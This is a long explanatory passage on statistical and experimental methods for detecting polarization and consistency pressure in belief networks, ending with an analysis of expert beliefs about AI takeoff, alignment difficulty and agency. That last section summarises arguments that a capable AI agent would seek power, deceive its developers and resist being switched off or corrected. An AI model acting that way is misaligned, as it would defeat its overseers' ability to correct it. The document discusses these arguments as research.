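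Researchers can spread the answers out by adding a random amount of up to half a step to each, as the table assumes, or they can work out the cutoff from simulated one-peaked answers on the same seven options. Town C then has a dip of 0.05, which is borderline with 100 people and well above the cutoff of about 0.015 with 1,000. With 50,000 people the cutoff is around 0.002, and a slight preference for round numbers or for the middle of the scale can produce a dip larger than that, so a significant result in a survey that large may not be evidence of two camps.

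*Mixture models* treat the distribution as a blend of bell curves, and researchers test whether two curves fit better than one. This test can detect groups that don't produce separate peaks. If two groups are equally large and equally spread out, the blend has two peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A mixture model may therefore correctly identify two groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, even though a graph of everyone's opinions has a single peak. It may also fit two curves to Town E, because one bell curve can't describe a lopsided distribution well.

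In a related method, Gestefeld (2022) breaks down the distributions of attitudes in European surveys into groups of people with similar positions, and distinguishes moderate from extremist polarization. This would separate Town C from Town D, which matters because strong pressure in the magnet-based models pushes people to the extremes.

Some measures use only the order of the answers, so they need no assumption about the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". The last column of the table shows one of these, the agreement measure of the political scientist Cees van der Eijk. It is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when answers spread evenly over the scale, and −1 when half the people are at each end. But it is lower for Town B than for Town C, so it can't be used to tell one wide peak from two moderate ones.

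A more direct method for ordered answers is to look for a valley, which is an answer that fewer people choose than some answer below it and some answer above it. In Town C, 8 people choose the middle answer and 28 choose each of its neighbours. The difference of 20 is more than three times its sampling error of about 6. Researchers usually pick the valley after seeing the data, so the test must allow for this. In very large samples, they also need to require a minimum depth in addition to statistical significance.

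Combining data before testing can create or remove peaks. Suppose two countries each have a single peak like Town A's, with a standard deviation of 1.33. If their averages differ by more than about 2.7 points, the combined data will have two peaks even though neither country is divided. Averaging each person's answers to several questions can hide divisions. If people split into camps on each of ten questions, but their answers to different questions are unrelated, most people's averages will be near the middle.

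Extremity is not evidence of two peaks either. The average distance from the midpoint is 2.38 in Town E, where people nearly agree, and 2.32 in Town D, which has split in half. A researcher who measured only extremity would rate Town E as slightly more extreme. Much of the older research measured extremity.

### From thinking to extremity

In the 1970s the American psychologist Abraham Tesser asked people to evaluate something, then had some of them think about it for a short time while others did an unrelated task. Those who had thought about it tended to give more extreme evaluations afterwards, without receiving any new information. Because Tesser assigned people to think, the difference can't be explained by people with extreme views choosing to think more. The experiments therefore support the step from attention to extremity in the attitude models, but if everyone started out slightly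 in favour and moved further in favour, the result could be a single peak at one end.

In *Thought- and information-induced polarization* (1994), a Florida Atlantic University thesis, college students rated social issues before and after thinking about them, reading about them, or both. Their attitudes became more extreme after they read mixed information, particularly on issues they had not been much involved in before. In the models, information that favours neither side can push people towards the extremes if it makes them pay attention, though it should not move the average. Students who already cared about an issue may have moved less because they started near the ends of the scale.

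Latané and Nowak's 1994 proposal allows opinion on important subjects to gather at one extreme or both. In 1998 Latané and a colleague tested one of its predictions, that people hold more extreme views on subjects they consider more important. The prediction held for all 14 political issues they examined, at the individual and group levels. It also held for general political involvement and general liberalism.

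However, general political involvement did not predict how extreme people were on specific issues. Partisanship likewise predicted how extreme people were in their general liberalism but not on specific issues. The researchers concluded that importance and extremity are related only when measured at the same level of generality. Interest in politics as a whole would therefore be a poor guide to the pressure among someone's beliefs about a vaccine.

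The middle answer is also a problem in these studies, because people with no opinion often choose it as the least committal option. Uninvolved people will then appear moderate and involved people extreme, even if involvement has no effect on anyone who has an opinion. Offering "don't know" as a separate answer helps.

### Testing for jumps

Opinion can have two peaks for many reasons, so *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes* (van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt, 2003) sets out a stricter procedure. It begins with *catastrophe flags*, which are signs that a system follows a cusp. Each flag corresponds to a separate hypothesis about attitudes. The flags include two peaks, a middle position that few people hold, sudden jumps and hysteresis. A single survey can reveal only the first two, because researchers need to follow the same people as the evidence changes to detect jumps and hysteresis.

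The procedure also fits the cusp directly to data. In its standard form, the probability of finding a person at opinion x is proportional to

exp(ax + ½bx² − ¼x⁴)

where a represents the balance of evidence and b plays the part of attention. The distribution has two peaks when 27a² is less than 4b³. With balanced evidence (a = 0), any positive b gives two peaks, but with b = 1 they are only 28% higher than the middle, which a small survey would easily miss. With b = 2 they are 2.7 times as high. If the evidence leans strongly enough to one side, the distribution keeps a single peak even when b is large.

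Researchers can let a and b depend on survey answers, for example by using trust in doctors to predict a and involvement to predict b, and then check whether the cusp fits better than an ordinary regression. This avoids dividing people into high and low involvement at an arbitrary point. It also requires measuring both involvement and the evidence on each side, whereas most survey studies measure involvement but not the evidence. *The dynamics of attitudes* (1998), a dissertation that combines data from almost 500 students who discussed social and political issues, also treats attitudes as a joint product of involvement and evidence.

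### Connectivity and the strength of an attitude

The study of American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 is the largest test of connectivity. Dalege and colleagues used data on 18,795 participants in the American National Election Studies to estimate 54 networks, one for each combination of three levels of interest in the campaign, two candidates and nine elections.

To measure connectivity, they treated a strong link between two beliefs as a short distance and a weak link as a long one. They then found the shortest route through the network between every pair of beliefs and averaged the lengths. The average was 2.44 in the least interested groups, 2.07 in the middle groups and 1.80 in the most interested ones. Shorter routes mean a more tightly connected network, so connectivity rose steadily with interest.

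The researchers then tested whether tightly connected attitudes behave like strong ones. Participants had rated each candidate from 0 to 100 before and after the election. In groups with tighter networks, the two ratings were more similar, and the first rating better predicted how people voted. Across the groups, average route length correlated at −0.66 with rating stability and at −0.71 with how well the first rating predicted the vote.

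These correlations are large partly because each data point is a group. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the individual variation, so the same relationship would look much weaker from person to person. Differences in variance and sample size seem unlikely to explain the results, which were similar after controlling for both. Interested voters might have had more varied opinions, which tends to raise correlations, and group size affects how many weak links the estimation method deletes. The networks of three of the least interested groups split into unconnected pieces, and the researchers handled these in a way that made them look more connected than they were, which worked against their hypothesis.

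The most interested groups may contain more committed supporters of both parties, which is harder to rule out. Like the readers of the two newspapers, these supporters would give correlated answers even if no belief influenced another, and their ratings would be stable and match their votes. Questioning the same people repeatedly might settle the matter, but Dalege and colleagues point out that people whose beliefs are very tightly linked hardly ever change any of them. Beliefs that never change provide no information about their links, so the method works worst on the people with the strongest pressure.

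The study also did not test the shape of the opinion distribution. It shows that interest, connectivity and stability go together, which the models predict both above and below the threshold.

### Genetically modified food

The GM food survey comes closer to the central prediction. Dalege and colleagues recruited the 973 participants in May 2022 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about the safety of GM food and related moral and political beliefs. The participants then read a short quotation from a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which states that there is no evidence that GM food now on the market is harmful to eat, and rated the safety of GM food again.

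As the models predict, views were more two-peaked among people who valued consistency, and these people changed their views less after reading the quotation. Dalege and colleagues based the first finding on the average of each person's beliefs and confirmed the smaller change with a statistical model of the relationships among the measures.

The researchers support the difference in shape with a plot of the distributions, which is weaker evidence than a test that allows for sampling error and the seven answer options. Rating habits could have produced the two peaks. These habits may also have contributed to the smaller change, because someone who has already chosen the safest possible answer can't move any further when told that GM food is safe. Looking only at participants who began on the unsafe side would remove that problem. The study was not preregistered, so readers can't tell which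 comparisons the researchers had planned. The youngest recorded age is 10, presumably a typing error or a careless answer.

The second survey used a national probability sample and measured a different kind of attention, how often people discussed GM food, vaccination or climate change with a friend. People who discussed these topics more often held slightly more extreme beliefs (a coefficient of 0.08), so the association was again with extremity. Frequent discussion may make people more extreme, or people with extreme views may bring the subject up more often.

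### Five surveys in 79 countries

Hoffstadt and colleagues ran the broadest test, using five large representative surveys from 79 countries over eight years, including the joint European and World Values Surveys of 2017–2022. The surveys covered general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union and COVID-19 vaccines. Because the usual tests for two peaks work badly when questions have few answer options and samples are very large, they introduced a measure designed for such data and criteria for classifying how far opinion had divided.

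Higher involvement was associated with more extreme attitudes, as in older research. The data on COVID-19 vaccines also confirmed the predictions of the Hierarchical Ising Opinion Model. For political orientation and the EU, involvement either had no effect on the pattern of opinion or was associated with patterns that contradicted the model.

Specificity is the obvious explanation, but it can't explain everything. The successful test used a survey devoted to one topic, and a 1998 study found that general involvement doesn't predict extremity on particular issues. However, the same study found that general political involvement did go with more extreme general liberalism. A left-right scale is about equally general, so political orientation should have been a reasonable place to find the effect.

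A better explanation may be that "left" and "right" are labels for a loose collection of views, not an attitude network in the relevant sense. A parent's beliefs about a vaccine, by contrast, all bear on whether to use it. Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *SimPol*, estimated belief networks for 23 countries from the 2016 European Social Survey. The correlation between left–right position and a person's other beliefs averaged between about 0 and 0.1, depending on the country. Positive and negative correlations cancel in such an average, so individual links may be stronger than the average. Still, left–right position went with other beliefs in a consistent direction in Western Europe, and much less so in Eastern Europe. Accordingly, opinion in their simulations polarizes more in Western countries when people care strongly about coherence. If loose links explain the failure, involvement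 should divide opinion on the left–right scale more in Western Europe than in Eastern Europe. Researchers could check this in existing surveys.

The balance of evidence could also differ between subjects. In a country where most news about the EU is favourable, the models predict that involved people will gather on the favourable side, since attention amplifies evidence as well as links. A pattern that seems to contradict the prediction of two peaks may then be consistent with the underlying equation. But if researchers don't measure the evidence, they can use this explanation to excuse any failure of the prediction.

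COVID-19 vaccines were unusual in two ways that favour a split. People's attention rose within months, so many would have settled at an extreme before the evidence could draw them to one side. They also had to make a yes-or-no choice about whether to be vaccinated. Such a choice can produce two camps even if underlying beliefs form a single peak, because people may adjust their stated opinions to match what they chose. GM food involves less of a forced choice, so a preregistered version of that study, with a proper test for two peaks, would help to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of having to choose.

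Together, the studies provide good evidence that people hold more extreme views on subjects that matter to them. The evidence that stronger pressure turns one peak into two is much weaker. It comes from one plot and one topic in a large survey, and two other topics in the same project failed the test.

### Whether asking hardens opinion

If thinking about a subject makes opinions more extreme, filling in a questionnaire about it might do the same. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a conference abstract based on the Ising attitude model, proposes that a questionnaire can raise attention enough to "freeze" a person's beliefs, so that information she reads afterwards has little effect. In the mean-field model, if answering the questions raised a parent's attention by a third, taking her βJ from 1.5 to 2, the evidence needed to change her mind would nearly double.

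The abstract describes an experiment to test this and gives no results. The experiment starts from the *Solomon four-group design*, in which one group answers questions before and after receiving information, another answers only afterwards, and two others answer at the same times but receive no information. If the first questionnaire hardens opinion, the information should move people who answered it less than people who didn't. Three more groups would show how long the effect lasts. One would answer the first questionnaire well before the information, to see whether the raised attention fades. The other two would answer a delayed questionnaire, and one of them would also answer one immediately after the information, to see whether answering straight away preserves a newly changed opinion.

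For now this is a conjecture with some indirect support. Tesser's experiments support the idea that thinking makes attitudes more extreme, but they don't show that a few survey questions provoke enough thought to do so. The participants who discussed corn subsidies without reference to their identity did not become significantly more extreme, which counts mildly against the conjecture. Even if people who answer a questionnaire first do move less, they may just remember their earlier answers and want to repeat them. Memory and attention both fade with time, so a longer delay would not separate the two explanations. Asking some participants afterwards how often they had thought about the subject would be more informative.

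The GM food study had to measure beliefs before presenting the quotation in order to measure change. If the conjecture is right, those questions may have made participants more resistant to the quotation. Follow-up surveys have the same problem. Researchers need them to distinguish people who have settled in a camp from people who waver between the two, but if the first survey hardens opinion, people will look more settled in the second than they would have been had nobody asked.

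## How to tell consistency pressure from other causes of a split

Suppose parents' answers to a survey about a vaccine correlate strongly, and the number of favourable answers per person has two clear peaks, as the attitude models predict. This would not show that a parent's beliefs influence one another, because an unobserved trait or several more ordinary processes could produce the same answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to run an experiment or follow people over time.

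### A common cause that gives the same answers

*Item response theory* is a family of models that psychologists use to score tests. The models assume that each person has an unobserved ability, and that answers to different questions are unrelated among people of equal ability. In the vaccine example, the unobserved trait could be trust in doctors. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) showed that these models are broadly equivalent to Ising networks, although the two explain correlations between answers in opposite ways.

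For a fully linked network the proof takes a few lines. Let M be the sum of a person's N scores, each +1 or −1. If all the links are equal and the evidence is balanced, the probability of a combination of beliefs is proportional to exp(KM²/2), because the products of all the pairs add up to (M² − N)/2 and N is the same for everyone. If t follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of exp(at) is exp(a²/2). Setting a = √K·M gives

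exp(KM²/2) = average over t of exp(√K·M·t)

M is a sum, so the expression on the right is a product with one factor, exp(√K·bᵢ·t), for each belief. No factor contains two beliefs. Among people with the same t, the beliefs are therefore unrelated, and each is a yes with probability

P(yes | t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2√K·t))

This is an item response model with t as the trait. The trait doesn't follow the bell curve we started with, because the factors for each belief add up to 2cosh(√K·t) and not to 1. (The function cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x).) Its density is proportional to

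exp(−t²/2) × (2cosh(√K·t))ᴺ

which has one peak when NK is below 1 and two when NK is above 1. For three beliefs at K = 0.7, the peaks are at about ±2.4 and are three times as high as the middle. A parent at the upper peak answers yes to each question with a probability of 98%. If we forget the links and draw parents from this distribution, 42% still say yes to everything and 42% say no to everything, exactly as in the network.

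The mathematician Mark Kac used this identity in a lecture on magnets, and Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, note that people in quite different fields have rediscovered it several times. (One step of their printed proof has the wrong constant and yields exp(M²/4), but the conclusion stands.)

Networks with unequal links are also equivalent to a trait model, but that model may need several traits. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chain of three nodes in which the two ends have no direct link. The equivalent model has one trait for overall agreement and another for the contrast between the two ends. A single common cause would leave every pair of answers correlated even among people who gave the same answers to all the other questions. A missing link is therefore evidence against a single common cause,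 but not against several.

Epskamp and colleagues tested whether they could detect this difference in data. They simulated 500 people answering ten questions, once using a model with two underlying traits and once using a network with few links. The estimation method found two dense clusters in the first case and a sparse network in the second. With real answers, a sparse result would make a single trait less plausible, but a dense one would fit either a common cause or an attitude whose parts are tightly linked.

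#### What the shape can rule out

A common cause matches the network's pattern of answers exactly only if its distribution has the right shape. Suppose instead that trust in doctors follows a bell curve, and that a parent answers yes to a question whenever her trust plus some random noise, also bell-shaped, is above zero. If the answers to ten questions correlate at one third, every total from zero to ten yeses is equally common. In a network of ten equally linked beliefs with the same correlation, nine yeses are about 34% more common than five. A large enough survey could detect this difference. A single peak at that correlation would count against the simple network. Two peaks would rule out a bell-shaped trait, but not a common cause with a different distribution.

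The same limit applies to the most divisive questionnaires that Armanetti and colleagues studied, where factor analysis failed to reproduce several peaks. Their factor model assumed bell curves, so its failure is only weak evidence against common causes with other distributions. They acknowledge that network models are not tied to one mechanism and can recover meaningful structure from data that a common cause produced. Finnemann and colleagues likewise distinguish between using the Ising model as a theory of how beliefs align and using the same equation as a statistical description. A good fit supports the description but does not by itself support the theory.

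Both explanations may also be partly right. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) notes that researchers had independently proposed adding networks to item response models years earlier, because some answers stay correlated among people with the same level of the trait. For example, trust in doctors could explain most of the correlation between believing a vaccine is safe and believing it is effective, and direct influence between the two beliefs could explain the rest.

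### Pooling, copying and self-selection

A common cause can be the group a person belongs to rather than a psychological trait. In this invented example, 100 parents live in a district with good experiences of vaccination and 100 in a district with bad ones. Each parent judges separately whether the vaccine is safe and whether it is effective.

| | No to both | Yes to one | Yes to both | Correlation |
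|---|---|---|---|---|
| District with good experiences | 1 | 18 | 81 | 0 |
| District with bad experiences | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Both districts together | 82 | 36 | 82 | 0.64 |

Within each district, parents' beliefs about safety are independent of their beliefs about effectiveness. When we pool the districts, the beliefs correlate at 0.64 and the totals have two peaks. Fitting a network to the pooled answers would give an estimated consistency pressure of 0.76 between the two beliefs, even though neither influences the other.

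With more questions, smaller differences between groups are enough to produce two peaks. If parents in one district answer yes to each of ten questions 70% of the time and parents in the other do so 30% of the time, the combined distribution of yeses per parent has peaks at three and seven. Answers to any two questions correlate at only 0.16, below the 0.23 at which ten linked beliefs split.

Copying can have the same effect. Some parents might take all their views from a spokesperson who endorses the vaccine on every point, others from one who rejects it on every point, while the rest answer at random. The answers would then correlate across the population even though nobody has compared one belief with another. Copying can also link unrelated views, so a spokesperson's followers could share her opinions on both vaccines and parking charges. If she later changes her mind only about the vaccine's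 effectiveness, her followers will change that answer and keep the others.

Beliefs may also correlate because they jointly determine who ends up in the data. If people with consistent opinions are more willing to answer a survey about vaccines, the respondents' beliefs will correlate even if beliefs in the whole population are unrelated. Kruis and Maris prove that this kind of selection can reproduce any Ising network.

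The table below shows how strong each process would have to be to reproduce the three-belief example. The groups are the same size, and the parents who copy are split evenly between the spokespeople.

| Explanation | Flat distribution (25% at each total) | Two clear peaks (42% at each end) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked beliefs | K ≈ 0.27 | K = 0.7 |
| Two groups whose beliefs are unrelated | 79% yes in one, 21% in the other | 95% and 5% |
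| Copying whole sets of views | 33% of parents copy | 79% copy |
| Self-selection | consistent parents respond 3 times as often as others | 16 times as often |

In each column, all four processes give the same probability for each of the eight combinations of answers, so no analysis of those answers can tell the processes apart, however many people respond. Self-selection strong enough to produce two clear peaks seems unlikely in a well-run survey. Self-selection by a factor of three is more plausible in an online poll that anyone can join.

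#### Comparing people within groups

If the links came only from pooling the districts, they would disappear when the network was estimated separately in each one. If they remained, the district couldn't be the whole explanation, though some other group or trait still could be.

Groups need to be defined by something the beliefs could not have affected, such as the district where a parent grew up. Suppose beliefs about safety and effectiveness are unrelated and each divides parents evenly, and a sceptical newspaper is read by every parent who doubts at least one of the two, and by no one else. Among its readers, the two beliefs correlate at −0.5, because anyone who accepts one must doubt the other. A researcher who compared readers of the same newspaper to remove the effect of pooling would therefore create a spurious negative correlation.

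### Changing one belief

Experiments can distinguish a belief that influences others from one that is only correlated with them. In the three-belief network at K = 0.7, 90% of the parents who think the vaccine is effective also think it is safe. The two-group explanation gives the same figure. Suppose a researcher persuades a random selection of parents that the vaccine is effective, without directly changing their other beliefs. If the beliefs influence each other, 90% of these parents will then think it is safe. If group membership causes both beliefs, the share who think it is safe will stay at 50%. Epskamp and colleagues similarly argue that, in depression, treating insomnia should reduce feelings of worthlessness if the symptoms affect each other, but not if an underlying disorder causes both.

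No message persuades everyone, so suppose one raised the share of parents who think the vaccine is effective from 50% to 60%. The share who think it safe would then rise through the network to about 58%, and an experiment would need about 600 parents in each of two groups to detect that difference reliably. At K ≈ 0.27, where the distribution is about to split, the share would rise only to 53%, and the experiment would need about 3,500 per group. A small study that finds no spread from one belief to the other is therefore weak evidence that the two are unconnected.

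It is also hard to change just one belief. A message about effectiveness from a respected doctor may increase trust in doctors, which could then raise all the answers even if none of them influences another. Researchers could check for this by measuring trust before and after the message, or by comparing messages about effectiveness from sources that parents trust to different degrees.

Credences add a further complication, because evidence about one proposition should also change a coherent person's view of related ones. In an earlier example, a parent thought the vaccine 90% likely to be safe if effective and 50% likely to be safe if not. If evidence raises her credence in its effectiveness from 60% to 80%, her credence in its safety should rise from 74% to 82%. A change that spreads from one belief to another is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bias towards consistency. To detect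 such a bias, researchers would have to ask for her conditional credences beforehand and check whether her credence in the vaccine's safety changes by more than they imply.

### Whether central beliefs carry others with them

The Causal Attitude Network model makes the more specific prediction that changing a well-connected belief should affect the rest of the attitude more than changing a peripheral one. Much of the evidence for this is correlational, and Orr and colleagues point out that correlational studies lack the control needed to show what happens when a belief changes. They count among these studies one by Chambon and colleagues (2022) on attitudes in Britain and the Netherlands during the COVID-19 pandemic.

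The equivalence with latent variables makes the problem worse. The middle node of the three-node chain is the most central, and in the equivalent latent-variable model it is also the best indicator of the general trait, with a weight of 1.19 against 0.84 for the others. A central belief will therefore tend to predict someone's other beliefs and behaviour well under either explanation, but changing it would change the others only under the network explanation.

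Simulations avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the beliefs influence each other. Brandt and Sleegers (2021) used an Ising model of political belief systems to show that one theory could reproduce several findings that researchers had explained separately. This is a reason to take the theory seriously, but it does not test whether real beliefs influence each other.

In the simulation based on attitudes to Ronald Reagan, pushing the best-connected belief had a small advantage. Orr and colleagues contrast this with a mathematical result that assumes no outside influence and no randomness. Under these assumptions, a network returns to its stable state if more than half of its beliefs already match that state, so reversing a single belief can make a lasting difference only when about half or more of the beliefs don't match.

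The simulation applies a steady push to one belief, like a newspaper that keeps repeating the same story, whereas the mathematical result is about reversing a belief once and leaving it alone. The mathematical analysis also ignores the arrangement of links, so it can't show whether central beliefs matter more. Orr and colleagues present it as a complement to simulation and did not set out to settle the question.

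In the network of ten yes-or-no beliefs used earlier, a committed supporter at βJ = 2 who reverses one belief has a 98% chance of changing it back when she next reconsiders it. If something permanently holds that belief at no, her chance of answering yes to each of the others falls only from 98% to 93%, as long as she stays on the supportive side. A lasting change has more effect on an undecided person just below the mean-field threshold, at βJ = 0.9. Holding one belief at yes raises that person's chance of answering yes to each of the others from 50% to 64%.

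Orr and colleagues' point therefore still holds with some randomness and a lasting push. An experiment on central beliefs is most likely to succeed with people who have not yet made up their minds. Failure among committed people would be consistent with either a very tight network or a common cause.

### Raising attention without giving information

If attention strengthens the links between beliefs, getting people to think about a subject should make their beliefs about it correlate more strongly. Tesser's experiments increased attention without giving people new information, but they measured how extreme attitudes were, not how much one belief influenced another.

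Higher correlations wouldn't show that consistency pressure caused the split either. Epskamp and colleagues explain that in a common-cause model, correlations can change when the random noise in the answers changes. People who think harder may answer more carefully, and careful answers reflect the trait more closely. For example, if 79% of parents in a favourable group say yes when answering carelessly and 95% do after some thought, and the same percentages say no in the opposite group, attention would change the population's distribution from flat to two clear peaks without the beliefs ever influencing each other.

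People who start in the middle offer a better test. Above the threshold, a network has no stable middle position, so a parent with mixed beliefs who thinks carefully about them should move towards one side on most of them, and which side may depend on small accidents. If the split instead comes from a common cause, such as trust in doctors, and her trust is moderate, careful thought should leave her overall view moderate. Researchers would need to ask several questions before and after the period of thought, because someone who is really at one end could give one mixed set of answers by chance. They should also question some people only afterwards, in case the first questionnaire itself makes people pay more attention to the issue.

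The network explanation also predicts that paying more attention to a subject will make an opinion survive more contrary evidence and then collapse more suddenly. More careful answering alone would not have this effect. Researchers could assign some people to think about the subject, then give everyone the same series of unfavourable reports and question them after each one. This would take more effort than a single survey, but it would test the mechanism and not just how opinions are distributed.

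### Following the same people

Repeated surveys can show which belief changes first. If a scandal weakens parents' belief in honest testing and doubts about safety follow a week later, the first change may have caused the second. Alternatively, both beliefs may be responding to falling trust in doctors, but at different speeds. Surveys a year apart may miss the order because all the beliefs will have changed by the next survey.

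Dalege and van der Does (2022) repeatedly surveyed people about their beliefs on GM food and childhood vaccines, and tried to change those beliefs. People whose beliefs clashed more were more likely to change them later, and the changes tended to reduce the clash. We would expect this pattern from consistency pressure, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation measured at one time.

Chance inconsistencies would also tend to disappear when researchers ask again, even if no belief influences another. In the example with two groups, where 95% and 5% of parents say yes to each question, a parent with two yeses and one no probably belongs to the favourable group and gave the no by chance. If she answers afresh the next time, she has a 90% chance of saying yes to that question. In the linked network at K = 0.7, she has a 94% chance of changing the no to a yes when she next reconsiders it.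 To separate pressure from chance, researchers could ask each question twice within a short period and measure how often answers change by chance.

More frequent measurement could also reveal an approaching jump. In the mean-field equation, each round of updating multiplies a small deviation from neutral by βJ. At βJ = 0.5, a deviation shrinks to under 1% of its size in seven rounds, while at 0.95 it takes about 90. As a person nears the threshold, her answers on one day should therefore better predict her answers on the next. Recovery also slows before contrary evidence makes a committed person's opinion jump. Epskamp and colleagues cite evidence of such warning signals in people close to a transition in depression.

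A slowly changing trait would also make a person's answers similar from day to day, so high similarity alone doesn't distinguish it from consistency pressure. The sign of consistency pressure would be a rise in similarity before a sudden change in attitude. Researchers could look for this rise by questioning undecided parents every day in the weeks before they have to choose whether to vaccinate, although the questions might themselves trigger the change in some parents.

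## How to model expert beliefs about AI takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency

We can build the same kind of three-belief network for AI experts that we built for the parent, with takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency as its nodes. Researchers have already mapped many of the arguments that connect these subjects. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of disputed hypotheses in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) developed that diagram into a software model that accepts probability estimates. These maps show which claims support one another, but to build an attitude network we also need to know which arguments influence a particular expert.

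### Three propositions

Each node has to be a statement that an expert can accept or reject:

- **Takeoff:** Once AI can do the engineering work of AI research without human help, less than two years will pass before AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field.
- **Alignment difficulty:** It will be much harder to build advanced AI that reliably does what its developers intend than to build AI that doesn't but still looks good enough to deploy.
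- **Agency:** The first AI systems to surpass the best human scientists will pursue long-term goals of their own and not merely carry out tasks that people give them.

A yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, so an expert who says yes to everything holds the most worrying combination.

The takeoff statement leaves out the word "fast" because experts define it differently. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and counts minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades or more as slow. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. An 18-month takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and might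 be slow by Christiano's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses nearly the same start and end points as the statement above, and sets the length of a full-speed takeoff at 18 months. A two-year cutoff is close enough to that figure for experts to disagree about whether takeoff would be shorter or longer.

The statement covers only the speed of takeoff. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of the MTAIR project, separately covers whether AI will improve itself in a feedback loop, whether its abilities will jump suddenly, and how fast the economy will grow. An expert can expect a quick takeoff without a sudden jump in abilities.

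The alignment statement adapts a step from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), but his version is about AI systems that are already agents. An expert who expects AI to remain a tool could still agree that agents would be hard to align, so answers to his wording might show no link between agency and alignment difficulty even if she believes there is one.

Survey statements that overlap in meaning can correlate because of their wording. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts whether they agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". With the answers reversed, this statement would serve as the agency node. Another statement in the survey predicts that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. It asserts both agency and a form of misalignment, so its wording would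 make it correlate with both the agency and alignment difficulty nodes.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* points out that agency is also a matter of degree. A yes-or-no question hides the intermediate positions, and beliefs that allow such positions need more pressure before they split into two camps.

An expert's overall estimate of catastrophic risk is best left out of the network, because that estimate depends on all three beliefs. Comparing experts who give the same estimate would create spurious negative links, just as comparing readers of the same newspaper did in the vaccine example.

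### Takeoff and alignment difficulty

The main argument for a positive link is that developers need time to find and fix errors, and a fast takeoff gives them less time. The Global Priorities Project expects much more safety work to be done in a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, presumably because researchers can study the powerful systems themselves during takeoff.

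*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument but allows an exception for cases where someone has solved the control problem in advance. The MTAIR model, described in *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, includes this exception. In the model, developers can achieve alignment either by correcting misbehaving systems as they appear or by getting the design right beforehand. Takeoff speed matters mainly for the first route, so an expert who is counting on the second has little reason to link her beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

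AI might also speed up safety research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory at full speed spends half its computing power on making AI more capable and 5% on safety. Suppose better AI doubles what each chip achieves in both kinds of research. Takeoff would then last half as long, but the laboratory would learn just as much about safety during it. Time would be short only for work that AI can't speed up, such as passing laws.

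The link also weakens when people think alignment is either trivial or impossible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The extra time from a slow takeoff wouldn't help if he is right, and it wouldn't be needed if alignment is trivial. Speed matters most to people who think the problem is hard but solvable with enough time. The standard energy formula can't represent this, because it gives each link one fixed weight.

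In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments from podcast interviews. They compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. One root disagreement was whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Four other disagreements depended on it and would disappear if the two men settled it. This suggests that some other beliefs about AI risk depend on beliefs about takeoff. But "gradually enough" combines takeoff speed with alignment difficulty, since it depends on how much time safety measures need. The finding also fits poorly with Yampolskiy's own comparison, which would hold at any takeoff speed.

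The link between a fast takeoff and alignment difficulty could be negative for experts who most fear what Cottier and Shah call creeping failure, since they might think a slow takeoff makes alignment harder. When AI gains influence gradually, people have time to notice problems, but at each step the profits may outweigh them. Society could then come to depend on a system that drifts away from what people want. The MTAIR model instead assumes that dependence is greater when AI makes the economy grow faster. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that a fast takeoff would be less disruptive than a slow one if the first systems were designed correctly. This applies only once alignment has succeeded, so it gives no reason to think a fast takeoff makes alignment easier.

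### Agency and alignment difficulty

Carlsmith gives the standard argument for this link. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to seek it. Being switched off or corrected would stop the agent from reaching its goal, so it also has a reason to resist. Researchers call this tendency for different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims *instrumental convergence*. In the MTAIR model, systems that deceive people or seek influence are harder to catch misbehaving, so developers are less likely to be able to correct errors as they go.

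One optimistic argument that Koçak and colleagues collected is that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than evolved. People who argue this way reject both propositions, as we would expect if the link between them is positive. The argument might sound like a case against the link, but these people accept that such drives would be dangerous.

Alignment can fail without agency, which is one reason to think the link is weak. In the MTAIR project's "slow-rolling catastrophe", many AI systems optimise imperfect measures of what people want and together push civilisation off course, even if none of them seeks power.

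The link could even be negative if agents help with their own correction. A *corrigible* system tries to help its overseer, including by letting the overseer correct it. Some researchers hope that such a system would repair small errors in its own alignment and in that of any systems it builds. In that case, a system with a stable goal of being helpful might be easier to align than one with no goals. According to *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, supporters of this idea accept that it needs more theoretical work.

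The link could also be negative because developers may build tools instead if agents are hard to align. An expert who is pessimistic about alignment might therefore expect less agency. Carlsmith disagrees, because he expects strong incentives to build agents anyway. The sign of the link therefore depends partly on whether an expert thinks developers would avoid building agents they know are hard to align.

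### Agency and takeoff

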